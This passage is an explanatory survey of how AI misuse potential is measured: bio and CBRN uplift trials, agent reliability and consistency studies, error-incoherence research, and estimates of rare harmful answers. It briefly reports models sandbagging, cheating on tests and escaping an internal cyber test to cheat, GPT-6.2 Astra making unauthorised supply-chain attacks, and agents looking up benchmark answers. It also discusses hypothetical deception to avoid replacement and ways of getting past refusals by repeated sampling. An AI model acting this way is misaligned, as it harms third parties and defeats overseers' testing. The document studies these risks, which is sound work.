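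Those obstacles are smaller for a well-equipped laboratory. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The team had expert staff, extensive laboratory facilities and models adapted to the task, so its success does not show that a novice could do the same. Because the risk depends on an attacker's skills and resources, a single score cannot describe it for every kind of attacker.

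### What a model does without being asked

All these tests measure capability, which is only one part of misuse potential. Refusal rates and access controls need separate tests. The capability tests set a lower limit on what a model can do, but an upper limit is much harder to establish. Zhang quotes David Krueger, the critic of the division between accidents and misuse, as saying in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

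Capability tests also don't measure conduct, because the model attacks at the tester's request. An obedient model could solve Zero Energy every time and never attack anything unless told to.

A model's behavior can distort its capability score. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, lowers the score, while cheating may earn the model credit for tasks it did not solve as intended. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an internal cyber test and obtained information that helped them cheat, though the escape was also evidence of cyber skill.

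To study conduct directly, testers have to give a model the opportunity to do harm without asking it to. AISI did this in separate simulations in September 2026 and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Zero Energy runs could not have revealed this tendency, because AISI had told the model to attack.

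## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

A model that outscores most virologists on written questions may still do little to help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. To measure how much a model helps, researchers run uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one. These trials come closer to measuring misuse potential than tests of a model alone, because they include the person using it. But they are slow, and most have been too small to give precise answers.

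### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they have in mind, such as novices with no laboratory training, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group uses ordinary resources, usually the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other group also has a model. Assignment is random because more skilled or motivated people might otherwise choose the model, and researchers could not separate its effect from that of skill or motivation. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

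Researchers cannot ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so participants instead do a safe stand-in task that needs similar skills, or write a plan that nobody will carry out. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that performance on a stand-in does not always predict performance on the real task. They also recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, because a person who only passes on the model's answers adds nothing.

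The comparison with ordinary resources measures marginal risk, or what the model adds to resources people already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, using closed models or existing technologies such as web search as the baseline. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk for most of them.

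Researchers can report the effect as a difference or as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it)

A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give U = 5, although the first adds four percentage points and the second adds 60. If nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, this may happen by chance. If the true success rate is 5%, a control group of 20 has about a 36% chance of producing no successes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label for such studies, partly because the word does not specify what a study measured.

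### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial whose outcome Parry and colleagues asked people to predict. The trial is the largest of its kind in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus.

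Only four people with models and five without completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group got through 21 of them.

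Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

### What a small trial can settle

Nine successes in 153 people leave a lot of room for chance. As an invented example, suppose 9 of 100 people succeed with a model and 5 of 100 succeed without it. The ratio is 1.8, which looks like a large effect. The usual 95% interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

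√(1/9 − 1/100 + 1/5 − 1/100) ≈ 0.54

The logarithm of 1.8 is about 0.59. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from about 0.6 to 5.2. The model might have made people less likely to succeed or about five times as likely, so such a trial can neither confirm nor rule out a large effect. Researchers would need about 630 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 9%.

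Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis they had committed to in advance.

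The Active Site trial is more useful as evidence against large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should first decide how large an effect would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase, and then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They also argue that "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety, and that researchers should instead show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand. By that standard, the Active Site results count against a fivefold improvement for novices using mid-2025 models, but not against a doubling.

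### Larger gains at the computer

Novices gained much more in a trial done entirely on computers, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. The 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and more than 17% with models.

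The figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, although the researchers describe it as "4.16× more accurate" and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats it in that form. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%, about three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

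Novices using models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. On one of the three, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%, so the novices were getting only part of the help the models could give.

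The design has some weaknesses. Ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed order instead of a random one. Some participants had experience testing models. The models kept their safeguards, and 89.6% of the people using them gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That is weak evidence about how often the safeguards worked, because people may have been refused without mentioning it.

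Models helped on all but one task set, where people with models scored 53% and the control group scored 58%. For that set, everyone received the scientific paper that contained the key method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed most of the advantage of having a model, which would otherwise have come from finding the paper.

### Plans for four kinds of weapon

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial by number of participants, which tested planning. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, some with a model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

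The researchers compared new plans written with the model against new plans written with a search engine. They also let one group improve its earlier plans with the model on a second day, and compared the two versions. They counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale. The second comparison is weaker because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from having another day.

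Only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift. The quality of the model's advice does not explain the difference, because experts rated it as at least expert-level in 68% of the radiological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. Good advice adds little if people can find something similar elsewhere or if other parts of the plan still fail.

Gupta and colleagues also corrected strictly for the number of measures they tested, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. For that reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting uncorrected results as well. "No material uplift" in the other three fields therefore means the evidence did not meet a strict standard.

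Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A developer can use a trial to check whether its changes have reduced misuse potential in a particular field. The trial did not test whether the same changes made the model's behaviour more predictable.

### Why laboratory and computer results can both be true

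The computer-based trial and the laboratory trial measured different things. Zhang and colleagues gave novices well-formed questions written by specialists. In the laboratory, people had to work out what to ask, recognise wrong answers and do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lacked the background for this, and that watching a demonstration may teach some manual skills better than reading text. The control group also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so it had time to make up for a slower start.

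A laboratory trial can fail to detect a model's help even when the model is equally helpful in both settings. Suppose a project requires a correct plan and manual skill, and a model raises a novice's chance of getting the plan right from 20% to 60%. A trial of planning would easily detect this threefold increase. If only 10% of novices have the manual skill, regardless of whether their plan is right, the chance of completing the project rises from 2% to 6%. That is also a threefold increase, but with 75 people in each group, it would mean one or two successes without the model and four or five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

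Some researchers think the laboratory results understate the danger. According to an analysis reported in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the need for hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people claim, and current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus. A novice might not be able to follow even accurate guidance, but Active Site's results give the argument some support. More than half of the control group managed to grow cells, which the planners had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

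### Trials that developers run

AI companies have mostly run smaller trials. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the published results, and some appear below with their uplift ratios. The first comes from RAND, a research institute.

| Trial | Participants | Uplift ratio | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, planning a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, research tasks related to biological threats | 100 people | 1.15 | No |
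| Anthropic, weapons acquisition plans, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, later trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | 1.5 | No |
| Anthropic, later trial, Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | 1.7 | No |
| Anthropic, later trial, Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | 2.5 | Yes |

The ratios tend to be higher for newer models, but the tasks and scoring also changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another, so part of the difference between models may be noise.

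Some attackers may have scientific training. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise and gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology task. Graders counted how many of 18 possible fatal errors each protocol contained. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 fatal errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and they did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Even the best protocol had two fatal errors, so none would have worked.

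A later exercise with Claude Mythos 5 tested whether a model could replace specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using models and asked each pair to design a defence against a crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs. If all six pairs were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with the model having erased the specialists' advantage, but six pairs are too few to establish that. Every pair had the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift over ordinary resources. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours with the model, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without it.

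The choice of comparison matters even more in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company gave 20 novices five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used its open-weight model Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. This suggests that Beam adds little to what people can already download, although the sample is tiny. Reflection AI also concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial could not show that because it had no group using the internet alone.

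### Results that go out of date

New models appear faster than researchers can test them. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to a post by Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the study, for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and by December the tested models were well over a year old. Newer models may help novices more, and novices may have become better at using AI models.

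Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each new model. The plan would work only if a company could strengthen its safeguards after a worrying result, so it would not suit models whose weights are already public.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift between trials. They would use regression, a method for fitting a formula to past data, to relate the uplift ratios of older models to their scores on standard benchmarks:

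U = β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point. Developers could then estimate the uplift of a new model from its scores, and run a trial as a spot check or when the estimate passes a set threshold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model scoring 30% on a single benchmark had an uplift ratio of 1.3 and a model scoring 50% had a ratio of 1.9. A straight line through these points rises by 0.03 for each percentage point, so it predicts a ratio of 2.5 for a model that scores 70%. It predicts only 3.4 for a perfect score, so it could never predict a fivefold uplift, however dangerous later models became.

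Real benchmarks are already close to having this problem. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 scored 57% and 56% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with images, so a formula based on that test would predict no increase in uplift. But an outside panel that tried both models judged Mythos 5 more capable overall. The trials that would supply the formula's data are also few, and their results are inconsistent, as the two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. The formula might help developers decide which models to test first, but a low prediction is not yet a good reason to skip a trial.

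### Differences between participants

One person can account for most of a group's average score. In Reflection AI's trial, eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero and one scored 56. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1 instead of 6.6. For misuse, the exception may matter more than the average, because one capable attacker is enough to cause harm. But one person in ten is very little evidence of how common such results are. The 95% confidence interval for the share of novices who would do that well is 0.3% to 45%.

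This spread may reflect unpredictability in the model or differences between the people using it. The high scorer may have received unusually good answers by chance, which would be run-to-run variation, or may have been more able or persistent. Researchers cannot separate these explanations when each person attempts a task once. In the Active Site trial, some people hardly used the models and others used as many as 1.4 million tokens, yet heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

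Repeated runs without people show the model's own variation more clearly, because the differences between runs cannot come from the user's skill. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virology protocol by itself five times, each protocol contained between three and five fatal errors, though five runs is a small sample.

Variation in a model's answers can also affect how much it helps. Testers of Mythos 5 found that it gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions. A novice may be unable to tell which estimate to trust, so the inconsistency could make the model less useful for misuse. An expert who can recognise the best answer might benefit from asking several times, which could raise the model's misuse potential.

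## Experiments that give a model the same task many times

Five virology protocols are too few to show how much a model's work varies. Researchers measure this variation by giving a model the same task many times and counting how often the result changes. They have done this with dozens of models, on tasks ranging from handling airline bookings to counting coffee mugs. These experiments measure how consistent a model is, but a consistent model can still do things nobody expected.

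### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a model completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over k attempts,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success every time) = pᵏ

If p, the model's chance of success on each attempt, is 0.8, then in five attempts it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time.

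Which figure matters depends on the user. An airline that lets an agent handle refunds needs every refund to be right. Someone using a model to attack a computer program can often run the attack, see whether it works and ask again if it doesn't, so one success is enough. Variation is therefore a bigger problem for the airline than for this attacker, though it would hinder an attacker who had only one chance.

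### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an average success rate hides what an agent's failures are like. The Princeton group took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures:

- Consistency is how similar repeated runs are. Its four measures cover whether the agent succeeds, which kinds of action it takes, the order of those actions, and how much time and money it uses.
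- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data arrives in a different format, or when someone rewords the instructions, with one measure for each.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. One measure is calibration: an agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. Another is discrimination, or whether the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right. The third, the Brier score, combines the two.
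- Safety covers how often the agent breaks the rules of its task and how serious the violations are.

"Predictability" has a much narrower meaning here than in everyday use. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, although nobody can tell which tasks it will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask the agent to change or refund bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

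Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which left mainly variation from rounding and server load. They also used another model to reword each task in five ways, and in separate runs they injected faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%.

For each task, they calculated

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

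where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Success in all five runs gives a score of 1, success in four gives 0.36 and success in three gives 0.04. Failing all five also gives 1, because the outcome never changes. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks. Two agents can therefore both have an accuracy of 60% and score very differently. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

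Running each task only five times makes inconsistent agents look better than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score about 0.2 on average instead of zero, because five runs sometimes all give the same result or nearly so. An earlier version of the formula had the opposite fault. It gave zero to every task with mixed results, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results website. The range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, a blog post about the first draft, is therefore out of date.

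### Accuracy improved more than consistency

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The table compares Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, using figures from the tracker's page on each model. The last column gives the share of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's score and a perfect score that GPT-5.5 closed.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Shortfall removed |
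|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 74% |
| Overall reliability (safety excluded) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 63% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 28% |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 84% |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% | 90% |

Measured this way, overall reliability on τ-bench was not far behind accuracy, because the agents became much better at judging their own chances of success. Outcome consistency barely improved. Claude 3 Haiku already had a fairly high consistency score because it failed most tasks every time. The small rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, since there were only 26 tasks.

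Progress was slower on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, agents with accuracies of 20% and 75% have outcome consistency scores of 0.72 and 0.64. Capability, one part of misuse potential, can evidently rise a lot with little change in run-to-run variation.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, which gives their runs more ways to differ. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions. On GAIA, the agents' ability to tell which tasks they had got right did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

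Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent will also be consistent, at least in the limit where it never fails. But they think unattended, high-stakes work needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that current methods will reach them. They acknowledge that extending the recent trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within about three years. They don't expect this to happen, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

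The results come from only two benchmarks, each with one set of scaffolding, and the newest model tested is from May 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 runs, so recent agents may be considerably more consistent on at least some long tasks.

### Systematic and random errors

Outcome consistency does not show whether an agent makes the same mistake whenever it fails or a different one each time. The difference matters for misalignment because a model that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent direction, whereas a confused one may go wrong in many. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that more intelligent systems might be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess", and so less likely to pursue any single goal relentlessly.

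Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by dividing a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means all of its error comes from variance.

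The Brier score is a simple example. On a question with two options, each answer has a 1 for the option chosen and a 0 for the other. If the first option is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0) and the wrong answer is (0, 1). The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, so the wrong answer has an error of 1 + 1 = 2.

A model that always chooses the wrong option has an average answer of (0, 1). Its bias² is 2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. If the model chooses each option half the time, its average answer is (½, ½). This differs from the correct answer by ½ on each option, so its bias² is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Each answer also differs from the average by ½ on each option, so its variance is ½. The total error is 1, and the error-incoherence is 0.5.

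When errors are rare, error-incoherence can be high even if the model always makes the same mistake. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time and makes the same mistake in the remaining 1% has an error-incoherence of 0.99. On a question with two options, error-incoherence always equals the model's success rate.

Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about a model's attitudes, such as its view of being disconnected. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time. For the main multiple-choice results, the researchers used a measure based on probabilities rather than the Brier score,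 but both showed the same overall pattern.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were more incoherent in the group with more reasoning.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. On hard questions, their systematic errors shrank faster than their random ones, so random errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

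Developers can reduce random error by averaging several answers. Hägele and colleagues tried this with o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.5, averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.125 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it cannot send four versions of an email and then average them.

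### Whether future failures will look like accidents

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the result may look more like an industrial accident than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error due to variance does not show whether a model will pursue a harmful goal. A model could make very few errors, nearly all of them random, and still act against people's interests. If coherence is defined by that share, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is extremely coherent.

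Members of Hägele's team conceded in comments on RobertM's essay that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and that parts of their writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. They revised their blog post. But they maintained that if most of a model's error is random, any unintended goal is less likely to be the same across copies or over time. They also defended using trends in today's models to predict later ones, arguing that scaling laws often hold from very small systems to very large ones.

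Their defence works only if the tests include the situations in which a model would pursue such a goal. A model might make scattered mistakes on science questions and still deceive its developers whenever that could help it avoid being replaced. The team points out that this deception would count as bias, but it would show up only on a test that gave the model a chance to avoid replacement. Hägele and colleagues also say that systematic error could come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. They did not think this was a significant problem in their own tasks, which mostly had known answers.

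*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about longer reasoning. A long argument can plausibly support more of the possible answers to a question than a short one, which may support only one or two. The extra variety would then come from the questions rather than the models. If so, people can still expect more varied mistakes after long reasoning, but they cannot infer that the models become less coherent.

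The experiments are therefore good evidence of how 2025 models got hard questions wrong, but they only weakly indicate whether a much more capable system would pursue a goal of its own.

### Easy questions asked in slightly different ways

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all, and asked each of 18 models every question six times.

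The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The strictest measure was the probability that a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on it. The table shows results for the best and worst of the 18 models and three others.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries across four versions |
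|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The fall from about 97% to 86% is weak evidence of erratic behaviour, because a model that made mistakes purely at random would do much worse. If it had a 97% chance of being right on each try, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. If it instead always failed the same 3% of questions, each in a different set of four, it would pass 88% of the sets. The actual average of 86% is much closer to that second figure.

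GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly varied between runs. The share of questions it got right at least once in four tries was only 0.4 percentage points higher than the share it got right every time, so nearly all its failures were on questions it kept getting wrong. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the gap was 31 points. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the questions that a model didn't get right every time were ones it failed every time, and the other half had mixed results. These results fit the trend Hägele and colleagues saw on easy questions, where the errors of larger models were more systematic.

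Failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. When one of the 12 best models failed any of a question's four versions, it usually failed only one and got the other three right every time. Someone who tested the model only on those three, even hundreds of times, might never suspect a problem. Different models often failed the same version. In one spatial reasoning set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although the researchers had checked that it followed the same logic as the others.

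Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its score on the strictest measure by 42 points for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 for vision tasks. About 73% of all the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores understate how reliable the models are in everyday use. People also made mistakes, answering the original versions correctly 91% of the time. Nobody tested whether a person could get all 16 right.

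Such results can also go out of date when the system changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. When a company changes the model, its instructions or its tools, it needs to retest whatever the change might affect.

### Consistent behaviour that nobody expected

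None of these scores measures surprise. An agent that did something alarming in every run would have perfect outcome consistency.

While checking its software, the Princeton group found unforeseen behaviour of this kind in its own experiments. In many cases, agents answering GAIA questions had gone straight to websites that held copies of the benchmark and looked up the answers. The researchers discovered this by examining what the agents did. The consistency scores would not have revealed it, because an agent that looked up the answers every time would have seemed both accurate and consistent. The researchers blocked the sites they knew about and removed other clues to the answers.

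Repeating a task can still uncover rare behaviour that nobody foresaw, provided somebody reads the results. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs will usually be missed in five runs but will probably appear in 100. More runs of the same task will not help if the behaviour occurs only in situations that the testers have not tried.

### What the results imply for refusals

None of the three groups tested deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly excluded them, and their rewordings imitate ordinary customers who phrase the same request differently. An attacker would search for a wording that gets past the safeguards, so a model's average performance across natural rewordings can overstate how strong those safeguards are.

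The only data on refusals come from Kelly and colleagues, whose questions were all harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries. If these refusals had occurred at random, they would have affected about a third of the 136 sets of questions. They affected only six, so particular questions were causing the refusals.

The same distinction matters for harmful requests. A model that wrongly helps 1% of the time might have a 1% chance of helping with every harmful request, or it might always help with one request in 100 and never with the others. In the first case, an attacker can succeed by repeating a request enough times. In the second, repetition is useless, but an attacker who finds a request that works can use it every time and share it with others. A developer needs to repeat requests to detect the first problem and try many different ones to detect the second.

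A developer could make refusals more consistent by having a model decide five times, independently, whether to refuse a request, and then following the majority. If the model refused 80% of the time on a single try, the majority decision would be to refuse 94% of the time, but a single-try rate of 30% would fall to 16%. This method lowers misuse potential for requests that the model tends to refuse and raises it for requests that the model tends to grant.

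## Estimates of rare harmful answers at the scale of real use

A model that almost always refuses harmful requests will still comply with some if enough people ask, because its refusals vary from run to run. Researchers have tried to measure failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect, and to use small tests to predict how badly a model could fail in wide use.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

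Suppose a model wrongly helps with a harmful request one time in a million, and that each attempt is independent. Over a million harmful requests, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 1. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each harmful request, a million such requests will produce one failure on average. There is a 37% chance of no failures, but the average is still one because sometimes there are two or more. A billion harmful requests will produce 1,000 failures on average, and 95% of the time the number will be between about 938 and 1,062.

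OpenAI says it has more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Harmful requests are a small fraction of what people ask. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people each send one request a day and one request in 100,000 is seriously harmful. That makes 10,000 harmful requests a day. A model that fails on one in a million of these requests would fail about once every 100 days, while one that fails on one in a thousand would fail ten times a day.

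A typical safety test cannot distinguish between these two models. If a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Failures that developers never saw can therefore become prominent after release, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate p directly, with a standard error of ε, would take about p/ε² runs. For a rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error of one in a million, that is about 10 million runs.

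### Asking the same thing 10,000 times

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines "elicitation probability" as the chance that one sampled answer to a given request shows a given behaviour. A single refusal gives little information about this probability, because the model will usually refuse even a request whose elicitation probability is 1%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. They also collected one answer per request with the model always choosing the most probable token. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

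| Model | One answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

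Another model judged whether each answer was harmful, and its mistakes matter at this scale. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to draw a harmful answer even from a model that always refused. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that. If they were equally common for every model, false alarms could explain the apparent harmful answers to at most 17.9% of any model's requests.

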